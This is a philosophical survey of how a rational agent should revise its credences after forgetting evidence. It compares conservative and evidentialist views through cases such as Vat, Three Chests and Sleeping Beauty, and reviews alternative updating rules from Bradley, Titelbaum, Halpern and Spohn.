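Evidentialists often add that forgetting is not a fault. Timothy Williamson wrote in 2000 that "forgetting is not irrational; it is just unfortunate", and Moss remarked that it would be odd to call someone irrational for forgetting last night's dinner. Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2019) quote both remarks in *Don't forget forgetting* and disagree. They think the best case for exempting forgetting from criticism is that people can't control it, but they reply that people can't directly control their beliefs either, and can influence both indirectly. A doctor can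 train herself to recognise a pattern of symptoms, and anyone can repeat an important fact or write it down. Because memory is limited, a person also has more reason to remember that heavy objects fall than an unremarkable dinner.

Even if Williamson is right about the loss, his remark doesn't settle what the traveller should believe afterwards. She may be blameless for losing her evidence and still be wrong to keep, or to abandon, the belief it supported.

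### Changing one's mind only for a reason

*Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) bases the opposing answer on a principle of conservatism. The principle concerns a claim A whose truth won't change and some information E that an agent may be about to receive. If the agent's credence in A was independent of whether E was on its way, then receiving E, and nothing else, should leave that credence unchanged. It follows that an agent shouldn't change its mind when it receives information it already knew it would receive. The traveller on the mountain path can know exactly what she will experience inside the gate, and knowing this doesn't make her doubt that she is in the mountains, so having the experiences shouldn't make her doubt it either. In 2008 Schwarz argued only that it isn't irrational for her to remain confident, but by 2025 he was arguing that agents in several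 similar cases ought to remain confident.

In *Don't Stop Believing*, Carr defends a related rule, diachronic evidentialism, under which an agent should change its beliefs only by updating them on new evidence. Her rule is stricter than ordinary conservatism. Conservatism lets an agent keep a belief after forgetting the evidence for it, but an agent who conditionalizes throughout its life has to remember the evidence too. Her rule is still a form of evidentialism because she also counts forgotten evidence.

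Carr imagines an agent whose whole set of beliefs changes at random every minute, to show that a theory that judges beliefs only one moment at a time is missing something. Asked where she is from, the agent answers Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. At each moment her beliefs fit together perfectly and suit her experience. Carr thinks this agent is plainly doing worse than someone with stable beliefs, whether or not we call her irrational. Hedden describes a similar case, in which a demon keeps changing a person's experiences and erasing her memory of the changes. He accepts that her beliefs should change each time, and calls this bizarre and unfortunate but not irrational.

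The two cases differ if Carr's agent keeps evidence that her new beliefs ignore. An evidentialist could say that her evidence changes along with her beliefs, but Carr asks what this evidence could be. If it is her current experience, including any feeling of remembering, it supports only a few of a normal person's beliefs. Schwarz makes the same objection more bluntly in *Dynamic rationality*. If present evidence means present sensory input, you would have to suspend most of your beliefs about the room whenever you closed your eyes. Evidentialists must mean something else by evidence, and Schwarz complains that they rarely explain what.

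Conservatism faces two questions of its own. How can an agent follow a rule about its old credences if it no longer knows what they were? And if it does know, why should it prefer them to the old credences of two other people it considers at least as good at judging the matter? Schwarz thinks both questions rest on a misunderstanding. Conditionalization is a rule for how a state of belief should develop as information comes in. The old state matters because the process starts from it, and the agent doesn't have to look up a former credence and decide to adopt a revised version of it.

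In Schwarz's everyday example, you watch someone put two apples in an empty box and take one out. You should think that one is left, but only because you have kept the information that there were two. Hedden could reply that you remember the two apples, and that the memory is part of your present evidence. Schwarz expects this reply and objects that the norms of rationality then don't cover whether you should have remembered. He thinks something has gone wrong if you watched all this and now have no idea how many apples are in the box.

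His answer works well for an agent whose beliefs persist on their own. It is less useful to an agent that has lost both the belief and the evidence and wants to know what to think now, because knowing that the process went wrong doesn't help it choose a credence.

### Whether the surviving belief is itself evidence

Suppose you learned from a biologist that frogs have three livers, and you still believe it long after forgetting the conversation. Epistemologists have used cases like this against evidentialism, since your belief seems rational even though you seem to have no evidence for it. Schwarz doesn't rely on them, because your belief may be a sign that you once had good grounds for it, as with his own belief about carbon.

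This explanation works only if you have some reason to think your past beliefs were generally accurate. Dogramaci argues in *Forget and Forgive* that any reason you could give would be circular, because it would rely on the same beliefs and memories. He allows that trust in one's memory might be justified by default, without reasons. But then the belief about frogs does not ultimately rest on evidence in the way it was supposed to.

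Dogramaci's example is a coffee addict, Joe, who knowingly talks himself into believing that coffee is healthy and then forgets that he did so. If Joe's belief is now rational, it became so because he forgot where it came from, but if it is irrational, he still has no reason to revise it. Dogramaci lists epistemologists on both sides, many of whom offer only an intuition. He sides with those who call the belief rational, roughly because people criticise one another's reasoning to make testimony more trustworthy, and criticising Joe can no longer serve that purpose. The case is a problem for anyone who wants to let surviving beliefs stand without asking how they began. Schwarz avoids it by using cases in which the earlier belief was well founded.

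Schwarz had earlier tried to describe an agent that couldn't treat its own beliefs as evidence. His example compares two robots that collect tennis balls and put them in green baskets. Each has sensors and a small register that stores the positions of balls and baskets, and neither can observe its own past judgments. The Conservative model keeps each entry until it gets evidence against it. The Cartesian model wipes the register at every instant and refills it from its sensors, so when it detects a basket in the corner and then turns round to pick up a ball, it no longer has a record of where the basket is. The Conservative model does the job far better in almost any surroundings, and Schwarz concludes that it isn't irrational to work this way.

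A reader commented under the post that the information stored in the Conservative's register looks like present evidence. The robot can't observe its register, so the fact that the register contains a certain entry isn't part of its evidence. It does have the entry's content, that there is a basket in the corner, but if that counts as evidence, then every stored belief is evidence for itself. The traveller inside Shangri La could then justify her certainty about the mountains by the fact that she is certain, and the Present Evidence Principle would no longer support Arntzenius's verdict. To keep that verdict, an evidentialist has to count only some stored information as evidence and explain which.

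### Vat

In Schwarz's first case from 2025, someone else falsely holds the same belief as you, so holding it is no sign that it is true. On Monday you are confident that you are not a brain in a vat, and you start building a duplicate of your own brain to keep in one. On Friday you finish and switch the duplicate on. It now has the same experiences and apparent memories as you, and the same inclination to accept or reject any statement. How confident should you be that you are the one with a body?

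The evidentialist answer is about 1/2, given three assumptions. Your evidence makes it very probable that the world contains two live copies of your brain, one in a body and one in a vat, and that you are one of them. If two subjects in the same world are internally alike, your evidence can't be compatible with being one and incompatible with being the other. And if your evidence is compatible with two positions in the same world, it makes them equally probable. (Philosophers call the last assumption self-locating indifference, since it concerns where in the world you are and not what the world is like.)

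Schwarz thinks you should stay as confident as you were on Monday. You expected everything that has happened since, and you never thought you might turn out to be the duplicate if you were going to have one on Friday. Becoming unsure would also predictably make you less accurate. Your Brier penalty on the question would rise from almost nothing to 0.25, and you would no longer know where you were born or went to school. He also argues that becoming unsure would expose you to a sure loss on a pair of bets.

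His most striking argument is that evidentialism permits self-deception. Suppose you find a lump in your neck and think it is as likely as not to be cancer. You arrange for someone to make 100 copies of you and your surroundings, identical except that in every copy the lump is certainly a harmless cyst. Afterwards, you might be any of 101 people. According to the evidentialist, your credence that your lump is harmless should then be 100.5/101, or more than 0.99. Evidentialism is meant to rule out wishful thinking, yet you could follow it exactly and rid yourself of a reasonable fear by having copies made, which has nothing to do with your health.

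Evidentialists can give up one of the assumptions and say that evidence always favours being an ordinary person over being a brain in a vat, perhaps by 100 to 1. Your credence that you are the ordinary person would then be about 0.99. But on Monday you may have been more than 99% sure that you intended to build a brain, and that confidence would still have to fall, because the newly made duplicate had no such intention then. Evidentialists might also say that having a body gives you evidence that the duplicate lacks, so Schwarz replaces the vat with a machine that copies your whole kitchen with you sitting in it. In another case, aliens duplicate the Earth and, ten years later, turn everyone on the original into brains in vats. If you know their plan and have kept track of time, conservatism implies that you should end up confident that you *are* a brain in a vat. A built-in bias against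 vats only takes the evidentialist further from that answer.

But the duplicate also stays confident, and it is wrong. If both of you are certain of being the original, the penalties are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, compared with 0.25 if both of you are undecided. The accuracy argument therefore works only if the duplicate's errors don't count against your way of updating. Schwarz admits in a note that his argument depends on not counting the duplicate as you, and that this isn't obvious. To make it more plausible, he suggests building the duplicate by randomly altering copies of somebody else's brain until one happens to match yours. That breaks the link between your Monday beliefs and the duplicate's, but it also makes the case even less like any memory loss a person might really face.

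### Three Chests

Schwarz constructed Three Chests to block a tempting reply to Vat, that only genuine memories are evidence. You remember going to school, while your duplicate only seems to. On this view, your evidence would favour being the original, so evidentialists could agree with Schwarz about Vat.

A treasure is in one of three chests, red, green or blue, and you give each a credence of 1/3. On Monday the experimenter opens the red chest in front of you, and on Tuesday the green one. If you see the treasure on either day, at midnight the experimenter puts you into the state you would have been in if that chest had been empty. You know all this in advance. On Wednesday you seem to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is.

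| Where the treasure is | What you genuinely remember on Wednesday | Credence in blue if only genuine memories are evidence | Credence in blue if you retain what you saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Red empty, green empty | Close to 1 | 1 |
| Red | Green empty | 1/2 | 0 |
| Green | Red empty | 1/2 | 0 |

If only genuine memories count, your credence in blue rises from 1/3 to at least 1/2 whatever happens. You could exploit this by asking the experimenter to put the treasure in the blue chest if and only if your lump is harmless. By Wednesday, you would inevitably be more confident that the lump is harmless.

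Schwarz also objects that this way of updating loses accuracy, and it does compared with retaining what you saw. If we add up the Brier penalties for all three chests and treat "close to 1" as 1, the expected penalty, calculated before the first chest is opened, is 0 for retaining and about 0.33 for following genuine memories. Someone who learned nothing and stayed at 1/3 for each chest would have an expected penalty of about 0.67. So an agent who could follow her genuine memories would do better than that, even though her credence in blue would be biased upwards. But the experimenter leaves you in the same state on Wednesday wherever the treasure is, so you can't use that state to tell a genuine memory from a false one.

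Retaining what you saw runs into the same obstacle, with one odd exception. Suppose the treasure is in the red chest, and you have a built-in tendency to wake up on Tuesday certain that the red chest holds the treasure, no matter what you saw on Monday. The experimenter puts you into the state you would have been in if the red chest had been empty, but you would have been certain of red in that state too, so your belief survives. The same tendency would have made you badly wrong if the treasure had been in the green chest.

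Schwarz uses this oddity to distinguish two kinds of norm. One kind concerns only what an agent actually does. On this reading, an agent satisfies conditionalization if its new credences happen to equal its old conditional ones, so the agent with the lucky tendency has done nothing wrong. The other kind, which he calls architectural, concerns the agent's design, including what it would do in other circumstances. On this reading, the agent must be disposed to match its new credences to its old conditional ones whatever it learns. Schwarz thinks we naturally read rules of belief as design rules, and he reads his own that way, which means that nobody in Three Chests can retain what she saw.

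In Three Chests, Schwarz recommends an agent that ends up giving each chest a probability of 1/3. You know that your Wednesday beliefs can't depend on what you learn on Monday and Tuesday, so you should update as if you were learning nothing. An agent that retains its beliefs unless somebody interferes with them would always end up certain of blue. If the treasure were elsewhere, it could blame the experimenter, but its expected penalty would be about 1.33, twice that of an agent who gives each chest 1/3.

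Schwarz explains the reasoning with a simpler example in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*. Beauty knows that she will wake on Monday, and that on Tuesday she will wake with her beliefs reset to what they were on Monday morning. Any plan she makes on Sunday for what to believe on waking will therefore apply on both days. If she plans to be certain that it is Monday, her penalties will be 0 and 1, for a total of 1, whereas planning to be undecided gives 0.25 on each day, for a total of 0.5. Schwarz calls such rules fallback norms. They apply to agents who can't meet the ideal, and he derives them from the same aim of expected accuracy that supports the ideal.

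So Schwarz, a leading conservative, recommends giving up a well-founded certainty, as Arntzenius did, though for a different reason. His recommendation depends on exactly what the experimenter does. If she only gave you vivid images of an empty red chest, you should expect them, ignore them and go on believing what you saw. The same distinction matters in Shangri La, where Arntzenius mentions only the traveller's memories. If the gate replaces only her memories, a traveller from either path can keep believing what she believed on the way, and her later confidence will match the path she took. If the gate also sets her beliefs, she is in the same position as the robot sent to Shangri La, and the best design leaves her unsure.

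### Fission Gamble

In Schwarz's last case, the agent loses no information. The case therefore tests a reply an evidentialist might make to Three Chests, that conservatism fails exactly when an agent loses information and that evidentialism isn't to blame for such bad luck. You and your friend Pedro go to sleep, and an experimenter tosses a coin with a 99% chance of heads. If it lands heads, she puts you in one of 100 identical rooms, chosen at random, splits Pedro into 99 exact copies and puts one in each of the other rooms. If it lands tails, she splits you into 99 copies and leaves Pedro whole. Everyone wakes up, and you can tell that you are not Pedro or a copy of him. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

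For an evidentialist who accepts self-locating indifference, someone waking in one of these rooms has a 1/100 chance of not being a Pedro if the coin landed heads, and a 99/100 chance if it landed tails. Multiplying these by the chances of heads (0.99) and tails (0.01) gives 0.0099 in both cases, so the credence in heads should be 1/2.

You began with a credence of 0.99, and you always knew that whoever woke up with your memories would not be a Pedro. You still have all the evidence you had when you fell asleep. Schwarz thinks you should stay at 0.99, and here nothing prevents you from doing so. Counting only genuine memories as evidence doesn't help the evidentialist either. If people don't survive being split, and only survivors have genuine memories, your memories would prove that the coin landed heads, and your credence should be 1, which is also wrong.

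One objection is that if splitting would have killed you, waking up at all gives you new evidence. Schwarz replies that rules for updating apply wherever one state of belief develops out of an earlier one, whether or not the two belong to the same person. He and Hedden therefore agree that the metaphysics of personal identity shouldn't affect what anyone believes. Hedden considered a similar rule, based on psychological continuity instead of identity, but objected that continuity comes in degrees and that it is hard to see how a formula could account for them. He also found it unclear why a mere connection with some earlier mind should give you a reason to believe anything. Schwarz would answer this second objection by saying that the earlier state is the starting point of the process, not a reason for belief, but he admits that it is difficult to say where such processes begin and end.

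Not every time-slice theorist has to accept 1/2. *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* argues that they should treat essentially indexical information, which concerns who, where or when one is, as irrelevant to everything else. On that view, learning that you are not a Pedro would seem to have no bearing on the coin, so a time-slice theorist could also stay at 0.99.

The accuracy argument is also less decisive here than Schwarz suggests, because it depends on how we count the copies. If we average the penalties of everyone who wakes up as you, heads has a weight of 0.99 and tails 0.01, so the best credence in heads is 0.99. If we add the penalties instead, tails counts 99 times as much, because 99 people each incur the same penalty. The weights are then equal (0.99 × 1 and 0.01 × 99), and the best credence is 1/2. Schwarz notes a similar uncertainty about how to count your winnings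 and losses if the coin lands tails. In a related case, where a man wakes on one moon after heads and on two after tails, he recommends a credence of 1/2 in heads, which fits averaging; adding would give 1/3. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that Schwarz's defence of 1/2 fails in the original Sleeping Beauty problem, where Beauty's beliefs are reset only after tails.

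### Ideals and fallbacks

Neither side has to treat ordinary forgetting as a serious failing. Carr accepts that people can't make themselves remember everything, but she doesn't think this excuses them from the ideal. A man in a tinfoil hat may be unable to stop believing contradictions, but he still isn't ideally rational. She thinks that Williamson's word for forgetting, "unfortunate", is a gentler way of saying that it falls short of the ideal. Schwarz calls forgetting irrational, but only in the sense that working on a mathematical problem is irrational, because an ideal reasoner would already know the answer. He thinks it can be rational for creatures with limited minds to discard what they are unlikely to need.

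Carr compares the rules of rationality to traffic law. You should not get a speeding ticket, but if you get one you should pay it, and if you don't pay it you should attend your court hearing. A driver who has broken the first rule is still subject to the others. Likewise, an agent's beliefs should fit together both at each time and over time, and if the agent can't manage both, its beliefs should at least fit together now.

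Anna rolled a die a year ago and has no idea how it landed. Hedden would say she should believe what her remaining evidence supports, so her credence that it landed on six should be 1/6. Carr and Schwarz would add that an ideal Anna would still know the result, but the real Anna can't recover it, and they don't propose a better credence for her. The two sides disagree about what she should do only if she still has some of her old confidence about the result.

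## Which rules can replace conditionalization when evidence is lost?

Anna's die is an easy case because she forgot all her evidence about how it landed. Forgetting usually removes only part of the evidence, and the agent then has to work out what the rest supports. Conditionalization doesn't tell the agent how to do this, so several philosophers and a computer scientist have proposed replacements. Their rules generally require an agent that loses evidence to become less confident, which conservatives reject. The rules give the same answer for simple losses, but their answers can differ when the agent is unsure what has happened to its memory or what time it is.

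### Two reports about a mountain hut

Anna wants to know whether a mountain hut is open, and her credence that it is open is 1/2. Ben tells her it is open, and later Carla tells her the same. Each is right 80% of the time, whether the hut is open or closed, and their mistakes are independent. The middle columns of the table show Anna's credence in each combination before she talks to either of them.

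| Ben's report | Carla's report | Hut is open | Hut is closed | Credence in "open" after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 0.32 | 0.02 | 16/17, about 0.94 |
| Open | Closed | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Closed | Open | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Closed | Closed | 0.02 | 0.32 | 1/17, about 0.06 |

Ben's report rules out the bottom two rows. That leaves 0.40 for "open" and 0.10 for "closed", so Anna's credence in "open" rises to 0.8. Carla's report leaves only the top row, and Anna's credence rises to 0.32/0.34, or 16/17. Anna then forgets what Carla said, though she still remembers that they spoke. If she restores the row where Carla said "closed", her credence returns to 0.8.

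If Anna knows that she is about to forget, we can't redescribe her forgetting as a kind of learning. Her credence falls from 16/17 to 0.8, just as it would if she learned something four times as likely if the hut is closed as if it is open. But Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that one can represent a shift from an earlier credence function to a set of possible later ones as conditionalization if and only if they satisfy a general form of Reflection, the principle that present credence should match the credence one expects to have later. Anna expects to be at 0.8 while she is still at 16/17, so her credences violate Reflection.

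### Conditioning an ur-prior on what remains

The most popular replacement has the agent start afresh each time from an ur-prior. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, traces versions of the idea back to the 1950s. Writing up for the ur-prior and E for the agent's total current evidence, the rule is:

cr(X) = up(X given E)

We can treat the table as Anna's ur-prior. Her credence is 16/17 when E contains both reports, 0.8 when it contains only one, and 1/2 when it contains neither. The order in which she gains or loses the reports doesn't matter.

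Meacham explains that forgotten evidence influences ordinary conditionalization in two ways. The agent updates on everything it has learned since some earlier time, including what it has forgotten, and it starts from credences that reflect older evidence. Ur-prior conditionalization removes both influences because the agent starts from an ur-prior that reflects no evidence and updates only on its current evidence.

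Bradley quotes Brian Skyrms's 1983 description of a system that stores its original probabilities and its total evidence to date, and computes its current probabilities from the two whenever it needs them. If Carla's report were lost from the stored evidence, the next computation would give 0.8, with no special procedure for forgetting.

The answer depends on what counts as evidence. If E included everything Anna has ever learned, as Carr thinks it should, the same formula would give 16/17. The formula therefore supports reverting only if we have already decided that lost evidence no longer counts.

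It is also unclear what an ur-prior is. Meacham considers three main possibilities. An ur-prior might be the credence function the agent began with, though an agent that had always existed would then have none. It might represent the agent's present evidential standards, which are roughly what the agent finds plausible apart from its evidence. Or it might be any function that, when conditionalized on the agent's evidence at each time, yields the agent's actual credences at that time.

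Suppose Anna forgets Carla's report and ends up with a credence of 0.7. Her relevant evidence is the same as it was after Ben's report, when her credence was 0.8. No single function fits both credences, so on the last reading she has broken the rule. If ur-priors are present standards, she may have done nothing wrong, since her standards could have changed. For example, she might have become warier of hearsay without learning anything new about it. A rule that refers only to present standards works for an agent with no access to its past, but it doesn't require the agent to return to its earlier credence.

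### Comparing two times

Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, developed a rule called Generalized Conditionalization, which later became the core of the certainty-loss framework in his book *Quitting Certainties*. It relates an agent's credences at any two times, whichever comes first:

Cr₁(X given what the agent is certain of only at time 2) = Cr₂(X given what the agent is certain of only at time 1)

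If the agent has only gained certainties by time 2, the right-hand side is its unconditional new credence in X, and the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization. If the agent has only lost certainties, its old credence in X must equal its new credence in X given the certainties it lost.

According to Wilson's review of the book, *Michael G. Titelbaum* (2014), the motivation is Titelbaum's view that a claim should bear on other claims in the same way whether the agent is certain of it or merely supposes it. Being certain of A while supposing B should therefore lead to the same credences as being certain of B while supposing A.

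We can first apply the rule to the moments just before and just after Anna forgets Carla's report. Her earlier credence that the hut is open, 16/17, must equal her later credence that it is open given that Carla said so. This tells us what she should believe if someone reminds her of what Carla said, but not what she should believe until then. For that, we have to compare her present state with her state between the two reports. She was then certain of everything relevant that she is certain of now, so her credence must be the same, 0.8. If she had forgotten Ben's report instead, we could compare her present state with her state before either report. Her credence would again be 0.8, because that was her credence then that the hut was open given Carla's report alone.

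Wilson points out that the rule is essentially equivalent to ur-prior conditionalization if each body of evidence permits only one set of credences. But Titelbaum uses it more modestly, building a simplified model of a story to check whether the agent's credences break any requirement of rationality. Passing this test is necessary for ideal rationality but not sufficient, and a more detailed model can produce a different result. For example, a model of Anna that leaves out a relevant memory may wrongly classify her as irrational for responding to it.

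### Going back to an earlier credence

Bradley's rule is that if the only changes in an agent's information are that it learns E with certainty and later forgets E, its credences after forgetting E should equal its credences before learning E. Anna's credence was 0.8 before Carla spoke, so it should return to 0.8.

This rule is easy to follow for someone who remembers the earlier credence, but it covers fewer cases. If Anna had forgotten Ben's report and kept Carla's, she would have no earlier state to return to, because she never had Carla's report without Ben's. Bradley also has a more general rule that her earlier credence should equal her later credence given what she has lost. Applied to Ben's report, it requires her credence in "open" given that Ben said so to be 16/17, but it does not determine her present credence. She could work that out from the table, but only by using something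 very like an ur-prior.

Bradley defends his rules using principles about what evidence supports at a single time, such as Hedden's. He doubts that an argument like Greaves and Wallace's could establish them, since such arguments favour retaining. Like ur-prior conditionalization, Bradley's rules describe what the remaining evidence supports, not what the earlier self would have chosen.

One objection is that the agent may not remember its earlier credence. Bradley replies that rational agents must have some method of arriving at their starting credences and can use it again, although he admits that nobody has a plausible theory of this method. If several starting credences are rational and the agent has forgotten which was its own, he suggests averaging them. Suppose Anna forgets both reports and doesn't know whether her starting credence was 0.5 or 0.7. If she finds these equally likely,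 her credence should now be 0.6.

### Sets of possible runs

A model from computer science yields the same answer by representing which histories an agent can tell apart. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2018) uses a framework designed for reasoning about systems of several agents, human or machine. A run is a complete description of one way events could unfold over time, and a point is a run together with a time. At each point an agent has a local state, which contains all the information it can then access. The agent considers possible every point at which it would have the same local state.

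Anna's story has eight runs, because the hut may be open or closed and each of the two reports may go either way. The middle columns of the table give the runs' probabilities. When the agent knows the time, its credence in a run is the run's probability conditional on the set of runs compatible with its local state. After both reports, Anna's local state is compatible with two runs, with probabilities of 0.32 and 0.02. Once she forgets what Carla said, it is compatible with four runs. Their total probability is 0.50, of which 0.40 belongs to runs where the hut is open.

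In this respect the model works just like ur-prior conditionalization, with the probabilities of the runs as the ur-prior and the local state as current evidence. It also defines perfect recall precisely, as the condition that an agent's present local state always determines the sequence of local states it has been through, ignoring immediate repetitions. Halpern proves that an agent who has perfect recall and always knows the time updates by conditionalization, since the set of runs it considers possible can only shrink. By contrast, Anna's set of possible runs grows from two to four when she forgets.

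The model makes the strong assumption, though, that the probabilities of the runs stay fixed even when Anna forgets what happened, and that she still uses them to interpret whatever evidence she has left. It has no obvious way to represent an agent who forgets how reliable Carla is, unless we add runs in which Carla's reliability differs.

### Spohn's rule

Spohn (2017), in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, holds that when a person forgets something, rationality governs only how the rest of her beliefs should adjust. He doesn't try to say how confident she should then be in the thing forgotten. Like Williamson, he doesn't criticise forgetting as irrational, and he notes that it can raise a person's confidence as well as lower it.

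Suppose forgetting directly affects a list of possibilities F, of which exactly one is true. If P is the old credence function and P′ the new one, Spohn's rule is:

P′(A) = Σ over F of P(A given F) × P′(F)

This is Jeffrey's formula, which Spohn uses for losing information as well as for gaining it. He argues that someone who can't help forgetting should otherwise change their credences as little as possible. The rule gives the credence function that has the new values for F and is closest to the old function in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability functions are. He doesn't think the usual betting and accuracy arguments for Jeffrey's formula carry over to forgetting, because beliefs aim at truth and forgetting "aims at nothing".

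The rule requires every possibility in F to have had some credence beforehand, so it can't apply if Anna was certain of what Carla said. Suppose instead that it was windy and Anna was only 99% sure that Carla said "open". Anna's credence that the hut is open is 16/17 if Carla said "open" and 1/2 if she said "closed". If forgetting leaves her credence that Carla said "open" at f, her new credence in "open" is:

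16/17 × f + 1/2 × (1 − f)

Given Ben's report, Carla is 68% likely to agree with him, according to the table. If f falls to 0.68, Anna's credence that the hut is open falls to 0.8, as under the other rules. But if forgetting leaves her with no leaning either way about what Carla said, so that f is 1/2, her credence in "open" falls to about 0.72. That is lower than it was before she spoke to Carla, although she has forgotten only Carla's report.

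An advocate of ur-priors would say that Anna has made a mistake, because Ben's report gives her a reason to think that Carla said the same. Spohn's rule doesn't correct this, since it takes f as given, but it can describe fading memories. As f falls from 0.99 to 0.68 over several weeks, Anna's credence in "open" falls from about 0.94 to 0.8. The other rules produce the same decline only with an account of how the evidence becomes less certain. Bradley gives a version of his rule for evidence that an agent partly learns and then forgets, but it too ends with a return to the earlier credence.

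Forgetting Carla's reliability would be harder to handle, because it would change how strongly her report supports "open", and Spohn's rule keeps such conditional credences fixed. Spohn recognises the problem and suggests counting "open" itself among the things that forgetting directly affects. The rule would then take Anna's new credence in "open" as an input instead of calculating it.

### Remembering having been sure

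Suppose Anna forgets what Carla said but remembers that, after they talked, she was more than 90% confident that the hut was open. Because Ben had said "open", her credence after Carla's report could only have been 16/17 or 1/2. Only 16/17 is above 0.9, so Anna can infer that Carla also said "open", and her credence should be 16/17 again.

Ur-prior conditionalization and Halpern's model both give this answer if we count the memory of her confidence as current evidence, or as part of her local state. Bradley's rule for learning and forgetting no longer applies, because she hasn't simply lost what she learned. Spohn's principle of reverse reflection covers this situation. If you think your epistemic position has got worse, your present credence in a claim, given that your earlier credence in it was x, should also be x. If you think your position has improved, you should keep your present opinion.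 For example, someone who has forgotten a dentist's appointment but learns that yesterday she believed it was on Tuesday should now believe it is on Tuesday.

The principle works even if Anna has forgotten how many people she asked. She would then be unsure exactly what her earlier credence was, so her present credence should be an average of the values it might have had, weighted by how likely she finds each. All of these values are above 0.9, so the average is too.

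She mustn't count Ben's report twice. Her remembered credence of 16/17 already reflects his report. If she took that credence as a new starting point and updated again on what she still remembers from Ben, she would reach 64/65, or about 0.98.

Remembering the confidence is less useful if it wasn't always well founded. Suppose that one time in ten when Carla gives a discouraging report, Anna still talks herself into being more than 90% confident that the hut is open. On ur-prior conditionalization, if Anna remembers being that confident, she should think it about 96% likely that Carla said "open". Her credence that the hut is open should then be about 0.92, which gives her earlier confidence a lot of weight without deferring to it completely.

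Spohn leaves less room for such compromises. He holds that every change in belief is either for the better or for the worse, so one should either ignore the earlier opinion or adopt it. Someone who is unsure which kind of change took place can still end up somewhere between the earlier opinion and the current one. But on his view, if Anna is sure that forgetting made her position worse, she should adopt her earlier credence. That seems too trusting if her earlier self was sometimes overconfident.

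A remembered level of confidence also can't always replace the evidence behind it. If Anna learns that Ben was only guessing, her credence should fall to 0.8, the level Carla's report alone supports. She can work this out because she knows how many people she asked and how reliable they seemed. If she remembered only the number 16/17, she couldn't tell how much of it came from Ben's report.

### False memories and suspected ones

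Suppose something replaces Anna's memory of Carla's report with a vivid memory of Carla saying that the hut was closed. If Anna suspects nothing, ur-prior conditionalization leaves her credence at 1/2, since she seems to have one report on each side. Spohn's rule gives the same result if her credence that Carla said "open" falls almost to 0. Anna can use these rules to reason from a false memory, but not to detect that it is false.

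The verdict on a suspected memory depends on what counts as evidence. Meacham mentions two common definitions. The first takes an agent's evidence to be the strongest claim it is certain of. The second takes it to be whatever the agent's present experiences and apparent memories establish, which may be only that the agent has those experiences and apparent memories. If a traveller inside Shangri La is still certain that she came by the mountains, the first definition makes that journey part of her evidence, and conditioning any ur-prior on it gives a credence of 1 that she came that way. The second definition gives Arntzenius's answer of 1/2.

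Spohn also reaches 1/2, by reverse reflection. In his treatment, the traveller regards her position inside the gate as worse than her position before the toss, so she defers to her credence from before the toss. She must remember that credence to do this. If she had forgotten it, and the choice of path had depended on something less familiar than a fair coin, he thinks her credence could be anything. He admits that his treatment is incomplete, because her position improves on the path and then worsens at the gate, and his principles cover only one change at a time.

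Bradley extends his account of forgetting to cover doubt. If an agent completely distrusts its inference from E to some conclusion, its credence in the conclusion should be the same as if it had forgotten E. Partial distrust of the inference should have the same effect as partly forgetting E.

Suppose Anna seems to remember Carla saying "open" but thinks there is an even chance that someone planted the memory, in which case it would be no guide to what Carla said. Her credences should then be halfway between what they would be if she lost the report and what they would be if she kept it. Her credence that Carla said "open" should be 0.84, halfway between 0.68 and 1, and her credence that the hut is open should be about 0.87. Ur-prior conditionalization gives the same results, provided that the even chance already takes into account that she has the memory.

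### Losing track of the time

The approaches give different answers when Anna can't tell whether she has forgotten anything. Suppose Ben always reports in the morning and Carla in the afternoon. In the evening a drug erases Anna's memory of Carla's visit, but only if Carla said that the hut was open. Anna knows all this. She now remembers that Ben said "open" and has no memory of Carla's visit.

If Anna knows that it is noon, her credence should be 0.8, since Carla hasn't come yet. If she knows that it is evening, she can infer from the missing memory that Carla said "open", so her credence should be 16/17. If she doesn't know the time, she has to consider noon and evening together. She is in her present state at both times in a run where Carla says "open", but only at noon in a run where Carla says "closed".

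Halpern compares two ways of assigning probabilities. The first, which he developed with Mark Tuttle in 1993, counts each run once, however many of its points match the agent's local state, and gives Anna a credence in "open" of 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. The second, which generalises an argument by the philosopher Adam Elga, counts a run once for every matching point. This gives "open" a weight of 2 × 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.72 and "closed" a weight of 2 × 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.12, so her credence is 0.72/0.84, or about 0.86. Halpern proves that the two methods agree if and only if all the runs the agent considers possible contain the same number of matching points. For example, both would give 0.8 if the drug erased Carla's report whatever she said.

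The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each waking feels the same to her. Her credence in heads is 1/2 if she counts each run of the experiment once, and 1/3 if she counts each waking.

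Halpern argues that the difficulty comes from Beauty's ignorance of the time more than from her forgetting. The same model describes someone who forgets nothing but doesn't notice time passing, and who waits one period after heads and two after tails. He also proves that, for an agent with perfect recall, counting each run once agrees with conditionalization even if the agent doesn't know the time. Counting every waking conflicts with conditionalization because it lowers Beauty's credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever happens.

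This supports counting runs, but it doesn't help Anna much, because she lacks perfect recall. She is in the same local state at noon, when she has heard only from Ben, and in the evening, when she has also heard from Carla. Counting runs also has an odd consequence. If we divide each run's probability equally between its matching points, Anna's credence in "open", supposing it is noon, is about 0.73, although it would be 0.8 if she knew all along that it was noon. Halpern replies to a similar objection about Beauty that supposing it is Monday isn't the same as learning it.

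Spohn argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes, and he regards losing track of time as a change much like forgetting. Just before she wakes, he says, she has no idea which day it is and should find Monday and Tuesday equally likely. The chance that she is about to wake is then 3/4, because she always wakes on Monday but only half the time on Tuesday. Waking therefore gives her evidence that raises her credence in Monday from 1/2 to 2/3. Heads and tails are equally likely if it is Monday, and the coin must have landed tails if it is Tuesday, so her credence in heads is 1/3. He concedes that there is little argument for finding the two days equally likely beyond the lack of any reason to favour one.

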